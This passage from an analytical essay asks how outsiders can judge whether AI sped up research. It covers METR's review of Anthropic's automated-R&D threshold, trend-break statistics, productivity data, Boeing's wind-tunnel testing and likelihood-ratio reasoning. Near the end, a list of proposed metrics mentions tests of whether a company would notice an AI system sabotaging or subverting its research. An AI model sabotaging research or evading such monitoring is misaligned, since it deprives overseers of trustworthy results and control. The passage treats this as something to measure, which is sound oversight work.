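The factor of two mattered because of Anthropic's own safety policy, which Cotra explains has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in computing or other inputs. The second condition requires a judgment about what caused the progress, so the treatment of research computing could affect whether Anthropic has met the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. Anthropic told investors that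 it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company therefore had an incentive to report a lower figure, along with the usual commercial incentive to report a higher one, though neither proves that it distorted the estimate.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report. It found that a staff survey had too few participants and poorly designed questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

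### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted these details because they were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

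Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a competitor could save a lot of money by learning which training methods worked. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar argument and admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But the same details would help outsiders divide the credit between AI and people. For example, an estimate of progress in algorithms could show whether the improvement came from many small experiments, which AI makes easier to run, or from one large idea that a person had.

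METR's judgement is worth more than an unsupported statement from the company, because METR chose its own methods, saw evidence that Anthropic did not select for publication, and openly criticised Anthropic. But METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might read it differently. A second group with the same access could estimate AI's share before seeing METR's estimate. A result of 75% would give readers more reason to trust the 80%, even without seeing the data, while a result of 40% would show that the evidence leaves a great deal to judgement.

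### What outsiders could have inferred from published scores

Outsiders could have noticed an acceleration before METR published its figure of 1.9. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 in a later document for a Haiku model. METR's figure was therefore modestly higher than the numbers already public.

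The scores of released models did not show whether the faster pace would last. As Mowshowitz explains, someone who looked only at those models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. If the index normally rises by 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 9, the total for that year is 19 points, the same as if the rate had risen to 19 points a year. The next models' scores would differ under the two explanations. METR already had scores for some of these models, which Anthropic had built but not released, and those scores made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

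Published scores cannot show how much of the acceleration came from AI, because a model gets the same score whether its improvement came from AI, new staff or more experiments. Anthropic also publishes more relevant figures. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

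Anthropic also said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster Claude makes it. If that work had previously taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, they would get through everything 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mostly leads projects that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

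## Whether faster progress would be visible in the trend

METR measured Anthropic's acceleration against the company's own past. Outsiders can do the same for any technology with a long public record. They calculate how fast it improved before engineers had the AI tools, project that rate into later years, and treat the projection as what would have happened without AI. If the technology keeps improving faster than projected, there has been a trend break, a lasting change in its rate of improvement. The comparison doesn't require access to internal records, but it assumes that the old rate would have continued without AI.

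### Battery prices

The research firm BloombergNEF has tracked the price of lithium-ion battery packs since 2010. A chart from McKerracher, its head of clean transport, shows the average falling from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, or about 16% a year. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111, presumably after adjusting for inflation. Another 16% fall would have brought the price to about $93 in 2026, but it rose to $117, about a quarter above the old trend.

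The rise in battery prices did not mean that the technology had got worse. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*, reports that BloombergNEF blamed soaring demand for energy storage and disruptions to trade. Prices rose by 16% in North America, where tariffs and rules on local production pushed them up, and fell by 4% in Europe, according to IT之家's *BNEF：2026年全球电池价格多年来首次上涨，行业走向成熟* (2026). A decline in battery technology would not explain why prices rose in one region and fell in the other in the same year.

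A price can also fall too fast for technology to explain it. Packs for stationary storage became 45% cheaper in 2025, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), while Chinese factories were making more cells than the country needed and competing fiercely for customers. The price of those packs rose by 23% the next year, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). Someone looking for an effect of AI in 2025 could easily have mistaken the effect of the price war for one.

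The average also depends on which batteries people buy. In 2025 packs with lithium iron phosphate cells cost $81 per kilowatt-hour and packs with nickel, manganese and cobalt cost $128. If a tenth of all purchases moved from the expensive type to the cheap one, the average would drop by $4.70, or about 4%, even if neither type improved. A physical measure, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram, is not affected by tariffs or price wars, but it doesn't measure cost, which is what most customers care about.

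Forecasters can also draw the old trend in more than one way. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time alone, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each year, with forecasts based on cumulative production, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of the total ever made. The errors of the two methods were highly correlated, so the choice matters little unless production accelerates. Suppose each doubling cuts costs by 19%. If the total doubles every three years, costs fall by about 7% a year, and if it doubles every two years, they fall by 10%. On a chart of cost against time, a change from 7% to 10% would look like a break in the trend, although a larger market caused it.

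### Staying on trend may take more and more research

A technology that stays on its old trend may still have benefited from AI, because it might otherwise have slowed down. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers it takes. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

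In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues calculated that research productivity had fallen by about 6.8% a year in chips and 5% a year in crop yields. It had also fallen at more than 85% of the firms they examined. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

Suppose a chip industry that improves by 35% a year stops adding researchers. If their productivity keeps falling by 6.8% a year, the rate of improvement will be down to about 25% after five years. An AI tool that made the same researchers 40% more productive by then would offset the decline and keep the rate at about 35%. The chart would show a straight line even though AI had made the difference between 25% and 35%. But hiring 40% more researchers without AI would produce the same line, so the line alone can't show whether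 AI contributed. Plotting progress per researcher to see whether it stops falling would be more informative.

Even that comparison would measure only what AI adds beyond the usual supply of new tools. Chip designers got better design software throughout the period Bloom and colleagues studied, but research productivity still fell.

Some economists dispute the finding, and according to the OECD they disagree mainly about the choice of metric. If a fixed group of plant breeders adds 10 bushels an acre to a crop's yield every year, the gain is 10% when the yield is 100 bushels and 5% when it is 200. The breeders' measured productivity halves, although they add as many bushels as ever. Bloom and colleagues conceded in the 2017 version that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Their measure is still the relevant one for judging a trend,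 because people usually extend percentage trends.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes that ideas are getting harder to find. It uses 45 years of data on American firms and finds that patents per unit of research are increasing. Firms whose patents grow faster also tend to raise their labour productivity faster, and that link has stayed fairly steady. But firms' average growth, after allowing for growth in their patents, has declined. If this is right, extra inventions made with AI should still go along with higher productivity, but an outsider might see no rise in total growth, because the part that patents don't account for has been shrinking.

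### How long a trend break takes to show

Progress is uneven even without AI. The price of battery packs fell by 20% in 2024 (Energy-Storage.news, *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year*, 2025), then by 8% in 2025, and rose by 5% in 2026. A reader needs several years of such figures to tell whether the underlying rate has changed.

How many years it takes for faster progress to become visible depends on the size of the change and the amount of noise. Suppose we plot a technology's performance on a natural logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth is a straight line and a difference of 0.10 is roughly 10%. Each year's figure differs from the line by a random amount, typically 0.10, that doesn't affect the next year's figure. AI then raises yearly growth from 0.10 to 0.15, which is a large effect because progress becomes one and a half times as fast.

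We estimate the new growth rate by fitting a line to the yearly points since AI arrived. The standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake that noise causes in this estimate, after *T* yearly points is:

standard error = 0.10 / √(*T*(*T*² − 1)/12)

The quantity under the root measures the spread of the years around their midpoint. For five years it is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the standard error is 0.10/√10, or 0.032. The extra growth of 0.05 is about 1.6 standard errors. Statisticians usually want about two before they rule out chance, and a sixth year of data raises the ratio to 2.1. So it takes about six years to detect the change, even if we know the old growth rate exactly.

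The assumption that one year's luck doesn't affect the next is often too kind. A poor harvest may be over in a year, but if a factory finds a cheaper process by chance, the price stays lower. Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested both assumptions in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. Forecasts were more accurate on average when the model let shocks accumulate. In that case the standard error is 0.10/√*T*, which shrinks much more slowly:

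| Years of data with AI | Extra growth in standard errors, if each year's luck is separate | Extra growth in standard errors, if shocks accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

If shocks accumulate, faster progress would take 16 years to show up in a cautious statistical test. By then, AI would have made the technology more than twice as good as it would otherwise have been (e^0.8 ≈ 2.2).

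Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have noisier trends. Judging by that relationship, noise of 0.10 is realistic for a technology that improves by about 10% a year. The cost of DRAM, a common type of computer memory, fell by about 0.45 a year on the logarithmic scale, with yearly noise of 0.38. If AI made that progress one and a half times as fast, the difference from the old trend would still take more than 11 years to reach two standard errors.

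These figures are optimistic in two ways. If the extra growth equals two standard errors, we have only about an even chance of detecting it, because noise is as likely to lower the measured growth as to raise it. For a 90% chance in the easier case, we would need eight years of data instead of six. We also have to estimate the old growth rate, and many of Farmer and Lafond's records cover only 15 or 20 years. With accumulating shocks and 15 years of history, the uncertainty about the old rate alone is 0.026 a year, so the extra growth could never reach two standard errors.

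Four years are enough to detect faster progress if random variation is independent from year to year and we know the exact height of the old trend line and the year in which AI began to matter. Larger effects show sooner, as do effects on technologies with many new products a year. This helps to explain how METR could see Anthropic's scores accelerate within about a year. For most hardware, however, the effect can start to show only when products designed with AI reach the market, which can be years after engineers adopt the tool.

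A trend break would also not show what caused it. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their data, which ends before the current generation of AI tools. They concluded that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless, but a person who wants to credit AI with a particular break still has to rule out the causes that produced the earlier ones.

### Sudden jumps before modern AI

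A big enough jump would stand out from the noise at once. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 trends, including building height, bridge span and the speed of transatlantic messages. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the record came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units, had been rising by two units a year, and reached 800 five years later. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the record came 95 years early.

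AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress, from 63 events. It called a jump large if it was worth at least a century of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to plainly depart from it. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one such jump.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes very different causes for the ten events. Nuclear weapons drew on newly discovered physics and an enormous budget. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, but aeroplanes had been getting faster for years and had only lacked the range to cross. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles high, when the earlier record was about one mile. That jump may have been so large because nobody had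 previously wanted such an inaccurate weapon.

Whether an advance counts as a jump can also depend on the curve used to describe earlier progress. The *Great Eastern*, a gigantic steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing by a steady percentage, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was itself accelerating, as the record of British warships suggests.

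Each trend averaged about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, so someone who followed 1,000 technologies would see about one a year even without modern AI. This estimate is rough. It is too high for technology in general because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, but it could be too low for today because some of the records go back many centuries, when people built and measured less. Jumps of at least ten years' progress, including the less clear ones, were about six times as common.

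One surprising advance is weak evidence that AI was involved, because thousands of laboratories and companies are trying to set records and news coverage favours those that succeed spectacularly. Even if AI had doubled the frequency of surprising advances, half of those we saw would have happened without it. A cluster of them in fields that use AI heavily, with no similar increase elsewhere, would be much stronger evidence.

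The lack of a jump is weak evidence too. AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest set off the current wave of AI, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in the previous two years' results, although two years is a very short history. Penicillin didn't produce a ten-year jump in the trend of American deaths from syphilis either.

### What productivity statistics measure

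Averaging across many technologies can reduce the noise. If AI added 0.05 to the yearly growth of 25 technologies, each with independent shocks of 0.10, the standard error of their average growth in a single year would be 0.10/√25, or 0.02. The effect would reach 2.5 standard errors in the first year, provided we knew the old rates. In practice, a recession or a tariff affects many technologies at once, so the average is noisier than this calculation implies.

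National statistics average over the whole economy. The usual measure of technological progress is growth in total factor productivity, the output growth that remains after accounting for growth in labour and capital. Sytsma (2025) explains the calculation in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. If output per hour grows by 2%, and better-qualified workers account for 0.3 percentage points of that and more or better equipment for 0.9, the remaining 0.8 points are growth in total factor productivity. Because this figure is a remainder, it includes the effects of better management and errors in measuring everything else, as well as new technology.

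Inventions can take decades to affect these figures. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but American productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors, but the large gains came when they rearranged the machines. Companies invested heavily in computers in the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity surged only in the late 1990s.

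Accounting rules can make a useful technology look harmful at first. If a company spends $100 million on a factory, statisticians count it as investment, but if it spends the same amount developing an AI model, reorganising its work and retraining its staff, they count much of it as a running cost. Measured productivity may therefore dip while companies prepare to use AI and rise later, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve.

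### AI as a better method of innovation

A new technology also starts out as a small part of the economy. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of steam power. From 1760 to 1800, productivity in making steam engines grew by about 3% a year, but the industry was so small that steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth.

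Their paper treats AI as something that improves the process of innovation itself. Hybrid corn is an older example, because it gave breeders a method of producing better varieties for each region. In the paper's model, an upstream sector produces knowledge, such as software, designs and research results, and the rest of the economy uses that knowledge to make goods and services. AI makes the upstream sector more productive, which raises the economy's productivity in proportion to that sector's size. The improved knowledge also becomes cheaper, so companies use more of it. In the long run:

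extra growth = (*w* × *g*) + (*r* × *g* / *L*)

Here *g* is how much faster productivity grows upstream than elsewhere, *w* is the upstream sector's share of output, *r* is the share of income that goes to the owners of its products, and *L* is labour's share of income. Suppose *w* and *r* are both 10%, *L* is 60%, and AI makes upstream productivity grow by 3 percentage points a year more than it otherwise would. The first term is 0.3 points and the second is 0.5, so labour productivity grows by an extra 0.8 points a year. Over a few decades this would be a large gain for a rich country, but it is small enough that an investment boom or a recovery from a recession could hide it for several years.

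Bontadini and colleagues looked for an effect that had already happened by measuring how much software, including research on software, contributed to growth in American labour productivity. It contributed 0.4 percentage points a year from 2012 to 2017 and 1.0 point a year from 2017 to 2024, when total annual growth was 2.0%. Software therefore accounted for half of the growth in the later period and half of the acceleration between the two periods. The researchers conclude in their abstract that AI "can already be seen in productivity statistics".

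That conclusion depends on treating software as a stand-in for AI. The calculation includes payroll systems, games and cloud storage as well as machine learning, and most of the later period came before ChatGPT. Businesses also bought a lot of ordinary software when staff began working from home during the pandemic. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive answer would require further research. Their result shows that software became more important to growth, which we would expect either if AI mattered or if there was a boom in ordinary software.

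### What the official figures show in 2026

Sytsma compared American economic growth from 2010 to 2019 with growth from 2023 to late 2025, leaving out the pandemic. The contribution of equipment and other capital changed most, rising from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year. The contribution of labour quality rose from 0.2 to 0.4 points. Total factor productivity, which better research should eventually raise, improved only modestly.

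These figures give little support to the idea that AI had transformed research across the economy by 2025, though they can't rule out large gains in particular fields. Spending on data centres and chips raises the capital contribution whether or not anyone uses them to invent something. Labour quality can rise because AI helps people learn, but also because companies hire fewer beginners, which makes the average worker more experienced. The period is also too short to distinguish a change in trend from a few good years.

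Surveys provide more direct evidence of AI use, but their headline figures don't isolate research and development, and a change in wording can look like a break in the trend. Goldschlag reviews them in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. The US Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey found that about 4% of firms used AI in late 2023, about 10% in September 2025 and 17% in November 2025. Most of the increase between September and November came from a new question. The bureau had been asking about AI "in the production of goods and services" and began asking about its use "in any business function". By February 2026, the figure had reached only 18%.

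The new question is better suited to detecting AI in laboratories, since research is a business function. But a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements gives the same answer as one that uses a neural network to design turbine blades. Some respondents also don't know that their specialised software contains machine learning. And because a small number of large companies do much of the research, the percentage of firms that use AI is a poor guide to its use in research.

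The bureau's larger Annual Business Survey asks about AI in more detail, but not every year, and its results are about two years old when they are published. The 2023 survey found that about 6% of firms used AI between 2020 and 2022. Research using several years of the survey found a J-curve in manufacturing, with lower productivity soon after firms adopted AI and better performance later. Firms that use AI tend to be more productive and pay higher wages, but they are often larger, so these differences may have existed before they adopted AI.

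Another Census survey was due to ask firms how much they spent on AI in 2025. As of mid-2026, its latest published data were from 2023. Once the answers are published, researchers could compare how output per researcher changed at firms that spent heavily on AI and at similar firms that did not. They would also need each firm's research budget and staff numbers from before and after the spending, because a company that buys more AI may also be hiring more scientists.

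## Indicators for a single project and how to weigh them

To judge whether AI helped with a particular engine or chip, an outsider has to look for traces of how the engineers worked, because a trend across many products and years can't show what happened in a single project. Each trace has other possible causes, but several together can make an AI contribution much more or less likely.

### Eight things to look for

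| Indicator | What it looks like if AI mattered | What else could produce it | Where an outsider can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests per accepted design | Engineers build and test fewer versions before they approve one | Ordinary simulation, experience, more expensive tests, a less ambitious design | Observers at test sites, serial numbers, conference talks |
| Time from specification to first working unit | Shorter than for the last comparable product | 3D printing, a larger team, reuse of an old design | Contracts, permits, dated company posts |
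| Staff and spending per project | The same result with fewer people or less money | Outsourcing, cheaper parts, costs moved to another budget | Annual reports, job advertisements, professional networking sites |
| Design features that conventional methods do not produce | Shapes or layouts that specialists would not have tried | 3D printing, ordinary optimisation software, an inventive designer | Patents, photographs, teardowns |
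| Predictions recorded before the test | Dated forecasts that beat those of conventional software | An easy test, or a company that publishes only its successes | Workshops, conference slides, preprints |
| Results with the AI tool removed | Worse or slower designs for the same budget | A poorly tuned replacement | Technical papers, public benchmarks |
| Progress at rivals without the tool | Rivals fall behind after the company adopts it | Rivals with less money or fewer staff | Rivals' announcements, product data sheets |
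| Engineers' technical papers published after the announcement | The engineers describe a decision that the tool changed | Engineers who want to promote the tool | Journals, conferences, theses |

Doing the same work without the AI tool gives the most direct evidence, because it comes closest to showing what would have happened without AI. Both attempts have to have the same budget, and the comparison works best early in a project. Engineers who repeat a design search after an engine is finished already know roughly where the good designs are, so the tool will seem less useful than it was.

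Staff numbers are easy to misread because a company that benefits greatly from AI may keep all its engineers or hire more. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that people can become more valuable while some of the work still depends on them. Comparisons with rivals can also mislead. If a competitor keeps pace with no apparent AI tool, the company's tool may not have mattered, or the competitor may have a similar one that it doesn't mention.

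Technical papers often appear years after an announcement, but they can settle questions it left open. For the 2022 fusion record, later papers were the main evidence of how much of the design came from ordinary simulation.

Forecasts are most convincing when nobody could have adjusted them after the result was known. The Boeing engineer Edward Tinoco gives an example from ordinary simulation software in *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications* (2009). Several groups calculated how much a small fairing, a smooth cover where the wing meets the body, would change the drag of a model aircraft. Their answers disagreed, although they all used programs considered validated. Tinoco left out the predictions that showed suspicious airflow near the fairing and presented the rest in June 2006. NASA tested the model in October 2007, and the measurements confirmed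 the remaining predictions. The agreement would have been very weak evidence if Tinoco had waited until after the test to choose which predictions to leave out.

### How many wings Boeing tested

Boeing's use of computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which calculates how air and other fluids flow, is a useful historical parallel, although the programs did not learn from data. Johnson, Tinoco and Yu (2003), in *Thirty Years of Development and Application of CFD at Boeing Commercial Airplanes*, describe how CFD went "from a curiosity to a full partner" alongside older methods such as wind tunnels. Testing even a slight change to a wing's twist in a wind tunnel requires a new model, as Spalart and Venkatakrishnan (2016) explain in *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry*. With simulation, engineers could reject weak designs before anyone built them.

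Boeing gave figures for the wings it tested in news releases from Boeing (2003) and Boeing (2004). Michael Garrett, the company's director of airplane performance, gave others to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Michael Garrett* (2006). Doug Ball, a chief engineer at Boeing, gave a further set in the Council on Competitiveness' *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009). The 787, which Boeing at first called the 7E7, came about 25 years after the 767:

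| Source | Wings tested for the older airliner | Wings tested for the 787 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2003 | More than 50 (767) | No more than 12 expected | At least 76% |
| Boeing, 2004 | As many as 60 ("in the past") | Fewer than 12 expected | About 80% or more |
| Garrett | 77 (767) | 11 | 86% |
| Council on Competitiveness | About 77 (767) | 7 | 91% |

Garrett's chart also shows counts of 38, 18 and 11 for other airliners of the period. *Computational Fluid Dynamics* (2024), a paper on the method's carbon footprint, cites a later version of the Boeing engineers' history, in which the number of wings fell from 77 in the late 1970s to 10 in the late 1990s. The sources give different numbers, perhaps because they count minor variants differently, but the fall is at least three quarters in all of them.

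The headlines didn't mention simulation. Boeing called its 2004 release "Boeing 7E7 Wind Tunnel Testing Refines Configuration", and Aviation Week followed with *Boeing Maps Out Wind-Tunnel Testing for 7E7*. Both texts credited better simulation for the smaller number of wings, but someone who counted headlines about software would have missed it.

The choice of measure also matters. Boeing expected to spend more than 15,000 hours in wind tunnels on the 787, whereas *Computational Fluid Dynamics* gives about 10,000 hours for the 747, which Boeing developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Judging by hours, an outsider might conclude that simulation had saved no testing. *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D*, a NASA study (Malik and Bushnell, 2012), helps to explain the difference. Designing a large airliner's shape for cruising makes up less than 20% of the aerodynamic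 work. Engineers also need data on take-off, landing, emergencies and the forces on the structure, and these requirements have grown. Simulation was much less reliable for this other work, because the air often separates from the wing's surface and becomes turbulent in ways that are hard to calculate.

Ball said wind tunnel testing had fallen by about 50%. Tinoco gives the same percentage but limits it to "lines development", working out the aircraft's outer shape. Tinoco's narrower claim is easier to reconcile with the 15,000 hours.

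### Why the number of wings fell

Malik and Bushnell write that simulation was only "partially responsible" for the decline in wind tunnel testing. NASA's tunnels were old and expensive to maintain, and its Langley centre alone had closed 22 since 1980. NASA had also begun to charge projects for tunnel time that had often been free. The United States was developing fewer new aircraft, and engineers understood airflow near the speed of sound better than they had 30 or 40 years earlier.

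Some of these causes can explain why wind tunnels are used less, but not why fewer wings are tested per airliner. A country that develops half as many aircraft needs less tunnel time, but could still test 77 wings for each aircraft. Higher prices are a better rival explanation. Ball said that the price of wind tunnel testing had "skyrocketed" over 25 years, which would encourage any company to test less. If price were the only cause, we would expect Boeing to have accepted worse wings or greater risk. But according to Garrett's chart, the 787 is faster and more efficient than earlier aircraft, and Garrett testified that the tunnel measurements matched the simulations.

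The effect of experience is harder to separate from that of software. *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008), a set of slides, lists "lessons learned from existing products" alongside simulation and wind tunnels as a basis for the 787's aerodynamic design. A team that has already designed several good wings should need fewer attempts at the next one, even with the same software.

Boeing also did far more computing. Ball's slides show a 60-fold increase in simulation runs as the number of tested wings fell, and Garrett reported that the company's computing capacity rose from 4 units in 1996 to 355 in 2005. So engineers probably considered more designs than before, but tried most of them on a computer. This was partly brute-force engineering with cheaper experiments. The extra computers and the accurate programs made each other more useful.

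Simulation very probably mattered. According to a 2004 RAND survey of the industry, which Malik and Bushnell summarise, it roughly halved the testing hours needed to screen and refine designs, particularly for airliners at cruising speed. Garrett also said that the 787's wings took fewer people and less time to design, so three indicators pointed the same way, but all three came from one witness who was explaining the value of powerful computers to senators. Nobody has published how much of the 66-wing reduction in Boeing's testing was due to simulation rather than to experience or the price of tunnel time.

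### Combining the evidence for an invented rocket engine

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if AI mattered than if it did not. A ratio above 1 favours AI, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 tells us nothing. To combine several pieces of evidence, we start with the odds that seemed reasonable beforehand and multiply them by each ratio:

new odds = old odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ...

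We can then turn the odds into a probability by dividing them by the odds plus one.

Suppose a company announces a rocket engine that is clearly better than its last one. We'll say that AI mattered if the engineers would have needed at least six more months to reach such a good main design without their machine-learning tool. At first we consider this as likely as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. We then learn four things. The percentages below are invented, and they describe projects that produced equally good engines:

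| What we learn | How often it happens if AI mattered | How often it happens if AI did not matter | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability that AI mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 1 | 50% |
| The tool was in use before the design freeze | 100% | 50% | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| The number of tests per design halved | 60% | 20% | 3 | 6 | 86% |
| The budget doubled | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 3 | 75% |
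| The engine has an unusual geometry | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 82% |

The ratio for the design freeze comes from the dating test, which every project where AI mattered must pass. In this example, half of the other projects pass it too. If the tool had arrived after the freeze, the ratio would have been 0 and the claim would have failed regardless of the other evidence.

The doubled budget lowers the odds that the tool helped, because companies without a helpful tool more often need extra money to build such a good engine. It doesn't show that the tool failed, though. The unusual geometry raises the odds only slightly because 3D printers and ordinary optimisation software can also lead to strange shapes.

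Silence about AI is weak evidence as well. Suppose companies mention AI in 30% of the projects where it mattered and in 10% of the others. A mention has a ratio of 30/10, or 3, but silence has a ratio of 70/90, or about 0.78. If the announcement of this engine didn't mention AI, the odds would fall from 4.5 to 3.5, and the probability from 82% to 78%. In an industry where trade secrecy or patent law gives companies more reason to keep quiet, the ratio for silence would be even closer to 1.

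The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If AI matters in one such project in five, the odds start at 1 to 4 and the same evidence raises them to 1.125 to 1, or 53%. If it matters in four out of five, they end at 18 to 1, or 95%. The ratios are also uncertain. With even starting odds and more cautious ratios of 1.5, 1.5, 0.4 and 1.2, the probability is 52%. With more generous ratios of 3, 5, 0.7 and 2, it is 95%. An outsider who reports "82%" should also give the range of 52% to 95%, because the single figure looks like a measurement.

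### When two indicators share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether AI mattered. Suppose the company bought a new metal printer that can make shapes that were impossible before, which would explain the unusual geometry. The printer can also merge many parts into one, leaving fewer joints to leak, which could reduce the number of tests.

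If projects that halve their tests for this reason nearly always have an unusual geometry too, the geometry tells us almost nothing new. Its ratio should then be about 1 instead of 1.5:

1 × 2 × 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 3, or 75%

This removes the double counting, but it still assumes that halved tests are strong evidence for AI. If we find out that the company really did buy such a printer, we have a good explanation for the halved tests that doesn't involve AI. We might lower that ratio from 3 to 1.2:

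1 × 2 × 1.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.2, or 55%

One fact about a printer can remove most of the evidence that two indicators seemed to provide. The same problem arises when several news stories repeat one press release, or when one Boeing witness supplies three indicators. Before multiplying, an outsider should ask what else could have produced each pair of indicators together, and should treat as separate factors only those unlikely to share such a cause.

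### Why 82% is not AI's share of the credit

The 82% is the probability that AI saved at least six months, not the share of the improvement that AI was responsible for. The probability could be the same whether successful tools typically saved seven months or three years, so estimating the size of the effect requires different evidence, such as recorded times for similar work without the tool.

Changing the definition of "mattered" also changes the answer. If we required AI to have saved at least two years, the starting odds would be lower, because fewer tools are that useful. The ratios would change as well. Halved tests might be even more typical of projects in which AI saved two years, but they would also be more common in the comparison group, which would now include projects in which AI saved at least one year but less than two. Anyone who publishes such a probability should therefore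 state the threshold.

### Metrics that companies could report

Real likelihood ratios would have to come from records of many projects, and outsiders rarely see those. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI companies that use AI in their own research. The aim is to track how far AI has taken over the work, how much faster progress has become, and whether people can still supervise it:

- Five metrics come from experiments: AI's scores on research tasks, comparisons of people and AI working separately and together, tests of whether the company would notice an AI system sabotaging research, tests for other misbehaviour, and the computing power needed to reach a given performance.
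- Two come from surveys, which ask staff how much AI speeds up their work and what part it plays in high-stakes decisions.
- Three come from daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how often AI-generated work has defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research.
- Four describe the organisation: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, what the company uses its computers for, computing's share of research spending, and a list of what AI systems may do without human approval.

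Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics in combination, since none of them tracks automation perfectly. Several would carry over to physical engineering with some changes. An engine maker could publish the following without revealing its designs:

| Metric for AI companies | Version for an engine maker | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI compared on the same task | Teams with and without the tool design the same small part on equal budgets | The difference in hours and test results |
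| Computing power needed for a given performance | Physical tests and simulation hours needed to reach a given efficiency | An index, with the previous engine as 100 |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether the tool proposed or changed a design that a review approved | The share of reviews in which it did |
| Researchers' time | Engineers' hours on design, simulation, testing and checking AI's work | A percentage for each activity |
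| Defects in AI-generated work | Faults in AI-designed parts, before and after approval | The fault rate relative to other parts |
| Number of researchers | Engineers on the project at each stage | Totals |

Design review records would be especially valuable because they document actual decisions. A company could also give the dates when engineers started using the tool and when the design was frozen, which would let outsiders apply the dating test properly.

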